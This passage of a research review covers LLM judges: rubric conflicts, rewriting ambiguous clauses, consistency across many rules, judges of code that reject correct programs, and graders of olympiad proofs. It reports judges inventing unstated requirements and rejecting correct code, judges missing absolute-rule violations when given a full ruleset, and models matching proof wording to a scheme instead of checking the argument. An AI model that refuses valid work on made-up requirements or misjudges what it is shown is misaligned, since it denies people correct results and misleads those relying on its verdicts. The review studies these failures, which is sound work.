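When one answer won more criteria, GPT-6.1-sol always either chose that answer or named no winner. Counting criteria may be a reasonable default, but it makes the result depend on how finely the rubric divides each quality. For example, a rubric that splits completeness into two criteria counts it twice.

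The 29.8% may partly reflect the prompt, which allowed an explanation but did not require one. In 52 of the 119 cases, the judge returned only its comparisons and a verdict. It might have stated the deciding premise if the prompt had asked for it. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not be the only cause of the increase from 0 to 176 winners.

A clear rule for handling conflicts between criteria doesn't help if the judge finds no conflict. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot replies from MultiPref, a dataset in which people compare replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, four raters had agreed which reply was better on each criterion, and the criteria favored different replies. With the Pareto rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three Qwen models did so in 25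 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. Every winner followed from the judge's own comparisons on the criteria, which differed from the raters'.

In 7 of the 23 pairs with such a conflict, raters who agreed about every criterion chose opposite winners overall. This never happened in the 50 comparable pairs without a conflict, so these conflicts may have no single answer.

### Supported verdicts that the intended rater rejects

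A verdict can follow from the criterion scores and still be wrong for the person it is meant to represent, because that person may score the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues measured this on a larger part of MultiPref, without using a language model, by applying the Pareto rule to each rater's own scores and comparing the result with that rater's overall choice.

On 2,707 comparisons, the two differed 16 times (0.6%). When Pan and colleagues kept the rule and the overall choices but replaced the rater's scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, the number of differences rose to 780 (28.8%). Using the scores of just one other rater gave a similar rate, 29.9%, on a slightly smaller set, so averaging did not cause the increase.

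The 0.6% is probably low partly because people make their scores and overall choice agree. The 28.8% matters more for judging, because a language model is in the position of the other raters. If the model considers a step in a proof justified and the examiner does not, adding up the points correctly will not produce the examiner's grade.

In a second dataset, HUMAINE, an added premise removes some of the ambiguous cases. Raters compared conversations on four criteria and named an overall winner. Pan and colleagues required each criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40, with the weights summing to 1. If three criteria favour A and one, with weight w, favours B, then A leads by 1 − 2w, which is at least 0.20. The limits therefore settle every three-to-one conflict. If two criteria favour A, one favours B and one is tied, A's lead can fall to 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0, so the limits don't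 settle the case.

The weight limits raised the share of comparisons with a verdict from 78.0% to 80.5%. Among the newly decided comparisons, 3.9% of verdicts contradicted the rater's overall choice, compared with 0.9% among those the Pareto rule had already decided.

New verdicts went against the rater's choice more often on MultiPref (16 of 106, or 15%), where Pan and colleagues inferred limits for each rater from up to four of that rater's earlier choices. Stating the premise lets readers inspect the decision, but they can't tell whether it was a good decision without comparing it with the intended raters' judgments.

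### Rewriting the clauses that divide judges

If disagreement marks the ambiguous parts of a rubric, rewriting those parts should help, and a language model could do it without new human ratings. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

They used three datasets with human ratings. SummEval has news summaries graded by experts from 1 to 5, HealthBench has medical conversations that physicians checked against criteria, and USR Topical-Chat has replies from general conversations. The experiment took 129,770 requests to the judges and worked as follows:

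1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria, so the editor left those as they were. There were 75 clauses in all.
2. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material, which Han and Kim set aside for this purpose.
3. For each clause, Han and Kim calculated how often two judges gave different verdicts. They selected the most contested clauses, up to five and at most half of those for each quality being rated.
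4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after seeing the items that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where the judges had unanimously passed some items and failed others, it attached up to two pairs of these as examples.
5. The judges applied the new rubrics to the rest of the material.

As a control, the editor also rewrote clauses chosen at random from the ones not selected, using the same prompt and the same rule for examples. Each version of the rubrics had 23 rewritten clauses.

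The table shows how well the judges agree with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how well their combined verdict agrees with the human ratings. Agreement with the human ratings is measured by rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and by macro F1, an accuracy score, for HealthBench.

| Dataset | Measure | Original rubric | Contested clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
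| SummEval | Among judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval | With experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Among judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench | With physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR | Among judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR | With raters | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts did not detectably change (difference −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

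Earlier research had found that almost any edit that adds examples or context can make judges agree more, so the rise in alpha would be hard to interpret without the control. Rewriting the other clauses left alpha about the same, even though more of them received examples (16, against 12 of the contested clauses), so the choice of clauses mattered.

However, the control doesn't show that the contested clauses were ambiguous. Clauses that divide judges leave more disagreement to remove, whether the judges read the clause differently or find the judgment difficult. Replacing a difficult judgment with a simple cutoff would also raise alpha.

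Han and Kim suggest that agreement with people did not follow because the editor had no information about which reading the human raters used, and may have made the judges agree on a different one. Suppose an editor model was given a panel's three-to-two split on the quicksort criterion and inserted "worst-case". All five judges could then fail the algorithm, even if the criterion's writer had meant expected time. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and a few human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

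The other two datasets showed no effect by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance, which required a change in alpha of at least 0.05 with an interval that excluded zero. Alpha rose by only 0.027 on USR and fell slightly on HealthBench.

The HealthBench result is weak evidence that rewriting doesn't work, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 120 of the 799 test items. If the judges disagreed on those items as much as on the rest, the rewrites would have had to remove about half of that disagreement to raise alpha by 0.05. The five criteria also received no examples. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities, which left less room for improvement.

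Agreement with people may have changed even though no change was detected. The SummEval interval is compatible with a small gain or a somewhat larger loss, and Han and Kim did not test for equivalence. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the contested rewrites than after the control rewrites, but the interval for each difference included zero.

Another limitation is that the editor and three of the five judges are Claude models, so the editor may have chosen wordings that those judges read the same way. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain on SummEval, because agreement also rose among the three small judges, which come from different companies.

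A preliminary check found a different kind of misreading. A reply meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting entirely of such questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving an explanation. Criteria such as "the proof does not assume the conclusion" are also negative, so a judge could analyse a proof correctly and still return the wrong verdict.

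### One rule alone or the whole set

A judge's verdict on a criterion can also change when only the text around the criterion changes. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Six judges assessed 500 conversations between people and chatbots, both with each rule in a separate request and with all the rules together.

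In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a violation when it was shown only the rule against giving regulated advice, but reported none when it was shown all 57 rules, including that one.

The measure of consistency is simple. A verdict counts as 1 if the judge reports a violation, 0 if it reports none and ½ if it is unsure. Breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, so the verdict on the whole set should equal the highest verdict on any single rule:

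Y(ruleset) = max(Y(rule 1), …, Y(rule K))

Depending on the judge, about 10% to 30% of conversations failed this test with K = 2, and about 40% to 80% failed with all 57 rules.

These failures arose because the judges' verdicts on individual rules changed, not because the judges combined those verdicts incorrectly. When Liao and colleagues made the judges list a verdict for every rule before judging the whole set, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and in nearly all of these cases the judge was more lenient with the full set.

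The growth with the number of rules may partly reflect false alarms. Suppose a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each rule. It will then report at least one violation in 4% of conversations that break no rules when there are two rules, but in 68% when there are 57. Liao and colleagues had no reference labels, so they could show that the verdicts conflict but not which are right.

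In some cases the lenient verdict is probably better. Many of the largest differences involved rules of style, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge given only "Be creative" may fault a plain factual reply, while a judge also given "Be clear and direct" may reasonably accept it. Liao and colleagues point out that courts similarly interpret a clause in light of the whole statute, but they object to language models making such adjustments without a stated rule.

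Liao and colleagues are more concerned about rules that are supposed to be absolute. All six judges were less likely to report a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives other than the assigned ones when they were given the full set of 57 rules. On their project page, Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a "buzzed" user to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B reported a violation of the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when it was given that rule alone, but not when it was given all 57.

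Liao and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Listing every rule.** Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.
- **Training.** They trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, with rewards for overall verdicts that matched its separate ones. On new conversations, its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. It changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules.
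- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated procedure looked for conversations on which the rules were ambiguous and revised the rules to settle them. The two best revisions, tested with Gemma as the judge, made 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations consistent and about 4% inconsistent. Both added explicit priorities and exemptions.
- **Restoring OpenAI's ranking.** The original Model Spec ranks its rules in five levels. Adding these levels to the prompt made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

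Since both training and rewriting helped, Liao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes partly from the judges' reasoning and partly from the rules. The training result needs the same caution as the rise in alpha on SummEval. They trained the judges to match their overall verdicts to their separate ones, and note that the reverse would have been equally valid. Training in either direction would make a judge more consistent without showing which reading the rules' writers intended.

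The judges in this study assessed conversations, but marking schemes for proofs also list many requirements. A judge given a whole scheme might excuse a gap that it would report if asked about that step alone. A researcher could check this by presenting each requirement alone and as part of the full scheme.

### Which criteria divide judges most

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper about a software framework for rubric-based judging, reports how often two judges disagreed on different types of criterion. The judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, assessed reports by three AI research tools on 65 questions about AI research. Each question had its own list of points that a good report should cover, 931 in total. With three reports per question, this gave 2,793 pairs of verdicts, and the judges disagreed on 600 of them (21.5%).

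| Type of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mention of a point | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

Judges plausibly disagree more about whether a report analyses a method critically than about whether it lists certain items. The high rate for quantitative criteria is more surprising, but it comes from only 10 criteria, each applied to three reports. Even if the 30 pairs of verdicts were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 22% to 54%. The interval for enumeration, which comes from 9 criteria, would run from about 6% to 32%, so the two overlap.

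Rao and Callison-Burch assigned the types by searching for keywords, and a criterion could have more than one type. They present the rates as descriptive and don't claim that rewriting criteria of the contested types would improve agreement. Differences in strictness also explain some of the disagreement. In 452 of the 600 cases, Gemini marked the point as covered and Claude did not.

A test on technical answers in the same paper shows a clearer sign of ambiguity. Gemini 3 Flash marked college students' chemistry answers against 27 criteria, one criterion at a time. On a question about ionization energies, it agreed closely with the human graders on a criterion about core charge (κ = 0.93). On whether an answer "partially explains" the relationship between potential energy and ionization energy, it agreed with them for only 5 of 32 answers (κ = −0.39).

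Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the judge giving credit for partial explanations more readily than the graders did. The word "partially" may also be a cause, because it can mean "at least partially" or "only partially". A separate criterion covered full explanations. The graders marked the full criterion as met for 41.9% of all the students' answers to that question and the partial one for 17.1%, so they cannot have counted every full explanation as a partial one too.

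A judge that sees only the partial criterion has no information about this convention. On another question with a full and a partial version of the same criterion, the partial version again had the lowest agreement (κ = 0.11). Showing the judge both versions together, or changing "partially" to "only partially", would test this explanation.

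## Judges of code compared with tests

Code is convenient for testing judges because researchers can run it. In the usual design, a judge reads a requirement and a program and decides, without running the program, whether it meets the requirement. The researchers then run the program on a set of tests to get the reference label, which is "correct" if the program passes every test and "incorrect" otherwise. Many studies pair a correct program with a buggy one for the same requirement to measure both false rejection and false acceptance.

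Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gives an example where the judge and the tests agree. A function was supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing them with smaller ones. The judge, Claude Haiku, traced it on 35 and 21 and found that the pair became 14 and 21 and then stopped changing, so the function would never finish. It rejected the function and proposed a fix, which returned 7 and passed the tests.

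### Judges that reject correct programs

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models more than 700 short programs from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, all labelled correct. Depending on the prompt, the models had to give only a verdict, a verdict with an explanation, or both of these and a fix (the "full" prompt). GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval programs under the verdict-only prompt, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and 11.0% under the full prompt. The drop was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (78.0% to 67.0%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (59.1% to 53.0%).

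Two other prompts did not ask for a fix. The first had the judge list what the requirement demanded and check each item, and the second had it describe the required behaviour and the program's behaviour separately and then compare them. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval rose to 72.0% with the first and 85.4% with the second. None of the programs were buggy, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and the higher rates don't show that the judge became better at telling correct code from buggy code.

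*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) paired each correct program with a buggy one and tested five models. Farrag calculated from the results that the full prompt raised average false rejection from 41.9% to 60.7% and lowered false acceptance from 11.5% to 7.9%. False rejection rose most for GPT-4o on MBPP, from 35.9% to 87.9%. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it made Mistral Small more lenient, with false rejection falling from 35.9% to 31.1% and false acceptance rising from 6.7% to 14.6%.

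Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint:

| Main complaint | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the task does not state | 14.1% |
| A boundary is wrong, for example by one | 13.2% |
| The program conflicts with a requirement that the judge misread | 11.7% |
| Anything else | 12.8% |

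The last group includes assumptions about input types, speculation about crashes, and complaints about speed or style. Invented requirements were therefore common, but most explanations were claims that the program computed the wrong thing.

These categories depend on the labels. An alleged boundary error counts as imaginary only because the program is labelled correct. If the label is wrong, the judge may have found a real bug.

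### A replication with audited labels

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and audited the labels. The released MBPP tests defined checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different requirements. Eight programs labelled correct failed stronger tests. They appeared 46 times in total, so a judge that rightly rejected one of them could lose marks for it several times.

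The prompt also caused a problem by telling judges to ignore indentation errors. At least 28 of the "buggy" MBPP programs were correct apart from their indentation, so a judge that followed the instruction and accepted these programs would be marked wrong.

The audit removed programs whose labels the tests contradicted or could not confirm, and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. The resulting set had 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. After collecting the verdicts, Farrag checked the rejected programs against their written requirements and found that 79 of the 424 "correct" programs failed on valid inputs. The table shows false rejection under each set of labels.

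| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Full prompt | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 |
| Six current models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |
| Six current models, labels corrected after the check | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 |

All six models still rejected more correct programs under the full prompt, and the relative increase was similar. On the original labels, the full prompt multiplied false rejection by 1.45 for the older models and 1.37 for the current ones.

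The effect was smaller on the corrected labels than on the audited labels. Farrag had decided in advance that an increase of five points would matter in practice. The 95% interval on the audited labels, 4.0 to 6.7 points, includes that threshold, while the interval on the corrected labels, 1.1 to 3.2, is below it. False acceptance was about 1% under both prompts. Better models probably explain part of the improvement over the original study, but the sampling settings and system prompt also changed.

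The original study's remedy also worked less well in the replication. Jin and Chen ran both the rejected program and the judge's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the two behaved identically or if the fix failed where the program passed. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In the replication, the same procedure overturned 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct.

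Many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the program gave different outputs on some generated input, and in 64 of these the requirement allowed that input. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of the 64 cases and the program's output in only 2.

Letting a judge run code didn't prevent false rejections either. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, run Python while it reviewed HumanEval programs. It accepted no buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it ran only its own corrected version, which doesn't test whether the original program was broken.

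### Hardware modules and when the judge explains

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same imbalance in hardware design. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and simulation determined which modules were correct. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. The share of correct modules rejected ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 26.3%.

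Some rejections were based on requirements for a module's response time, reset behavior or coding conventions that weren't in the specification. Others were based on misapplied Verilog rules or on objections to legal constructs from SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language.

Asking for reasoning sharply reduced false rejection in some models, unlike in the Python studies. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3% when it had to trace the circuit before giving a verdict. Its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, but its overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 86.0%.

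The order of the verdict and the explanation may explain the contrast. Jin and Chen's full prompt asks for YES or NO first, and for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is NO. Mahmud tested order separately on three models that gave short answers. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Asking for a detailed trace after the verdict lowered accuracy by about 1 point, while asking for it before the verdict raised accuracy by about 13. Accuracy changed little for most models that already reasoned at length.

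Some of the hardware labels were also wrong. Six modules labeled "buggy" did the same thing as their references and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. They came from 5% of the original 120 pairs but accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent false acceptances, so Mahmud left them out of the main results. Only one correct module in the final set was misjudged by all 12 reviewers, and its specification didn't match the reference module.

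Mahmud had also removed tasks whose specifications were incomplete or contradicted the reference, so ambiguity is less likely to explain the remaining rejections. It could still explain a few, because a specification that doesn't mention resets may rely on a convention that engineers know.

### Specifications that a judge accepts too readily

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Verus is a tool for proving that a Rust program meets a formal specification. The proof is of little use if the specification doesn't match the original request, so the study tested whether models could write faithful specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

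Each specification states which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. Agarwal and colleagues test a specification by checking that it accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The test cases come from the site's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break one another's solutions.

GPT-5.3-Codex then judged 527 of its own specifications. It saw the problem, a few of the original tests and the specification.

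| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 310 | 49 | 359 |
| Judge rejects | 26 | 142 | 168 |
| Total | 336 | 191 | 527 |

The false acceptance rate is 25.7% (49/191), and the false rejection rate is 7.7% (26/336). In Farrag's replication, the judges accepted about 1% of buggy programs and rejected 10.6% to 16.0% of the programs labelled correct.

Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. The judge was assessing its own work, and the correlated errors described earlier suggest it would tend to repeat its mistakes. The errors it had to find were also real, whereas many bugs in the paired benchmarks were planted. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones.

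Missing conditions may be especially hard to notice. One Codeforces problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. The model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. To catch this error, a judge has to notice that the condition is too weak, even though every correct answer satisfies it. The study used a single judge and did not compare the specifications with another model's, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

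The false acceptance rate is better supported than the false rejection rate because each of the 49 accepted specifications failed at least one test. The 26 rejected ones passed every available test, but the judge may have found flaws that the tests missed.

### Algorithms described in prose

A judge can also assess an algorithm before anyone turns it into code. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, had models explain in writing how to solve contest problems. Gemini 3 Pro compared each explanation with a reference written by the problem's setter or tester, and judged whether the algorithm was correct.

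An expert competitive programmer labelled 22 of the explanations, and the judge agreed on 18 of them (82%, κ = 0.61). With so few items, the 95% interval for agreement is about 60% to 95%. A judge that called every explanation correct would have agreed on 15. The judge agreed with the expert on how serious the error was for only 3 of the 7 incorrect explanations (κ = 0.15).

Tests would have been an imperfect label here because they check the finished program and not the idea behind it. Models turned all 22 explanations into code. Of the 15 that the expert considered correct, 12 led to programs that passed, 2 to programs that were too slow, and 1 to a program that crashed. None of the 7 incorrect explanations led to a program that passed.

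The expert's labels also depended on how the criterion was read. Two of the "incorrect" explanations described an algorithm that would give the right answer but probably exceed the contest's time or memory limits. Under the rubric they were incorrect, which is reasonable for a contest, but they would be correct if the algorithm only had to work.

### Tests that enforce one reading

A program's tests can likewise settle a question that the request leaves open. *OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified* shows how often this can happen. The benchmark contains 500 real software problems from public Python projects. For each one, a model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests.

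In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems:

- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforced a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned. A solution could fix the fault and still fail because it used another name.
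- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. One description covered a single fault in a function for finding modular roots, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because the audit targeted problems that were hard for a strong model. These faults remained after an earlier check in which three experts reviewed each problem. OpenAI introduced that check partly because many descriptions in the original benchmark had several valid interpretations, but the tests covered only one.

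A model can also pass such tests by remembering the original solution. One set of tests required an "edit_only" parameter, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. A judge with the same knowledge might agree with the tests even if it couldn't infer from the description that the parameter was required.

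The audit concerned models that write code, but the same faults would distort a test of judges. The effect depends on the fault:

| Fault in the tests | Verdict from a judge that applies the request correctly | How the study records it |
|---|---|---|
| They miss a bug | Incorrect | False rejection |
| They require a detail that the request does not state | Correct | False acceptance |

Weak tests make a good judge look too strict, and overly specific tests make it look too lenient. Tests that cover only one of two readings can do either, depending on which reading the judge applies.

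### How much of the error is a difference of reading

Farrag's check of rejected programs gives the most direct estimate. At least one judge had rejected 135 of the audited "correct" programs under the full prompt:

| Result of the check | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program is defective | 77 | 57% |
| The requirement is ambiguous | 29 | 21% |
| No defect found | 23 | 17% |
| Earlier classification kept | 6 | 4% |

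Wrong labels therefore caused more of the apparent error than ambiguity did, and their share is even larger when counted by verdict. Of the 406 rejections that came with a usable fix, 285 (70%) were of programs that later proved defective. The other 121 were of 57 programs, and the requirement was ambiguous for about half of those programs.

The boundary between a defect and an ambiguity is unclear. At least 22 of the defective programs failed only at a numeric limit, for example when a number became too large for a Java integer. It is arguably open to interpretation whether a program written for a short exercise must handle such numbers. Counting these programs as ambiguous would raise the ambiguous share from 21% to 38%.

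A requirement can also contradict itself. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 for an input of 5. But 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. Whether a judge should accept a program that returns 4 for this input depends on whether the judge follows the definition or the example.

These shares are rough. Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, after seeing the results, so defects in accepted programs may remain undetected. Even when a requirement is ambiguous, the judge may have rejected the program for another reason, such as misreading the code.

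Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of the rejections they counted as errors may rest on another plausible reading of the task. Their categories allow only a rough check of this possibility. Invented and misread requirements, the two main complaints about what the task asks for, made up 26% of the explanations. Some of those complaints are probably plain mistakes, but others, such as a complaint about a boundary, could reflect a different reading.

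None of these studies clarified the disputed requirements and reran the judges. For the Java programs, a researcher could specify that every value fits in a standard integer. A judge that had rejected a program only because of overflow should then accept it, while a judge that had analyzed the algorithm incorrectly would probably still reject it.

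## Judges of mathematical proofs compared with expert graders

Researchers can't test a written proof by running it, so most studies compare a judge's verdicts with those of expert graders. The usual criterion is that a proof be correct and complete, but two experts who understand a proof equally well can apply that criterion differently.

### What "correct and complete" leaves open

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge models' proofs of 200 problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. On 240 answers, its verdicts showed high agreement with human ones. Where the two differed, Gemini tended to be stricter. The criterion doesn't specify which theorems a proof may cite, and Gemini marked proofs that used nontrivial, unfamiliar theorems as incomplete for not starting from first principles, even when they used the theorems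 correctly.

Guo and colleagues define an incomplete proof as one that omits "an essential component", but the definition doesn't specify whether the proof of a cited theorem is essential. Gemini's strict reading would suit an exam in which students must derive the results they use, but most research papers would count as incomplete under it.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, has two judge prompts that differ on which results a proof may use without derivation. The judge must penalize underived advanced results under one prompt but allow standard graduate-level theorems under the other.

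How large a gap to tolerate is also unsettled. On the QEDBench scale, a proof with a missing edge case earns 0.9 out of 1 and passes, while a proof with a small error that doesn't affect later steps earns 0.75 and fails. If a proof relies on the unstated assumption that n > 1 but the claim also covers n = 1, a grader could call the flaw either a missing edge case or a small error.

Partial credit can be ambiguous when the first step of a proof contains a wrong definition and the later steps follow correctly from it. A marking scheme that lists points for each step doesn't determine whether the later steps earn theirs unless it has a rule for errors that carry forward.

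How strictly a model judges proofs depends heavily on its prompt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* reports a test in which Qwen3-30B judged the same competition proofs under different prompts. With a general-purpose prompt, it accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt written for olympiad proofs, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of those it accepted were correct. Training the model on expert verdicts removed most of the difference between two prompts written for proofs. The researchers suspect that the training mainly taught the model how strict to be and did little to improve its mathematical reasoning.

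### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

In the October 2026 study that introduced the "Full" and "Blind" settings described earlier, Ospanov and colleagues tested judges on proofs with known flaws. They took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors for which a grader should deduct specific points. The resulting 48 solutions contained 71 planted errors, most often logical gaps (27) or misapplied theorems (18).

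Two experts independently graded the solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. The study then tested 20 models, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models.

No model reached 0.76. When models were given the marking scheme and reference solution, the best result was 0.69, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning, averaged over 16 runs. Without them, the best result was 0.53.

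The experts' lead over the best judge is less certain than it looks. The 0.76 comes from comparing two experts with each other, while each model's figure comes from comparing the model with the final grade. The sample of 48 solutions to six problems is also too small to establish a difference of 0.07. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so stronger judges may since have matched the experts.

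The marking scheme and reference solution together raised weighted kappa by only 0.06 on average, but the effect varied greatly between models. The table shows some results for the majority grade of 16 runs.

| Judge | With scheme and reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.42 |
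| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Together, the marking scheme and reference solution helped the first four models by 0.15 or more and made the other four worse. The study didn't test the marking scheme alone, so it's unclear which of the two made the difference. The reference solution may also have been unusually helpful here, because the flawed solutions were edited versions of it and a judge could find some errors just by comparing the texts.

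A marking scheme can make a judge less accurate. One solution to the fourth problem deserved a 2. Without the scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave it 1.94 on average, and its comments identified several geometric claims as unproved or false. With the scheme, it gave a 7 on all 16 runs. The scheme awards marks for proving that a point M is the centre of a certain circle. The solution asserted this, and Kimi gave the marks, although its comments without the scheme had identified flaws in the steps behind that claim. Ospanov and colleagues conclude that weaker models match the wording of a proof to the lines of the scheme instead of checking the argument.

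A second case may involve a difference in interpretation. A solution to the sixth problem defined a graph incorrectly and then applied Hall's theorem, a result about matchings, to it. The expert grade was 0, while Gemini 3 Pro's most common grade was 6. Gemini took off points for the definition but gave full credit for two later items.

Ospanov and colleagues treat this as a failure to carry the error forward. They also mention that a marking scheme for the 2026 olympiad includes overarching deductions for such errors. If the 2025 scheme had no such rule, Gemini may have applied that scheme as written, while the experts followed a convention.

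### A grader that argues for every grade

Taking a majority of 16 runs barely helped Gemini 3 Pro, because the runs agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions. Ospanov and colleagues therefore built MABGrader, which makes the model consider every grade:

1. For each grade from 0 to 7, the model writes a defence of that grade.
2. The same model, acting as a judge, rates how fair each defence is from 1 to 5. The program rescales this rating to between 0 and 1.
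3. The program chooses which defence the model should rate again. After 16 ratings, it returns the grade whose defence did best.

The third step uses a method for multi-armed bandit problems, which are named after a gambler who must decide which slot machine to try next. The program picks the grade g with the highest value of

μ_g + c·√(2 ln t / N_g)

Here μ_g is the average rating so far of the defence of grade g, N_g is its number of ratings, t is the current round, and c, set to 0.25, controls how much the program favours defences with few ratings. Suppose that in round 10 the defence of grade 5 has ratings of 1 and 0.5, and the defence of grade 4 has one rating of 0.75. Both average 0.75, but the formula gives 1.13 for grade 5 and 1.29 for grade 4, so the model rates the defence of grade 4 next.

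The table compares the weighted kappa of MABGrader with that of an existing grading prompt, ProofGrader, using the majority of 16 runs.

| Model | ProofGrader | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

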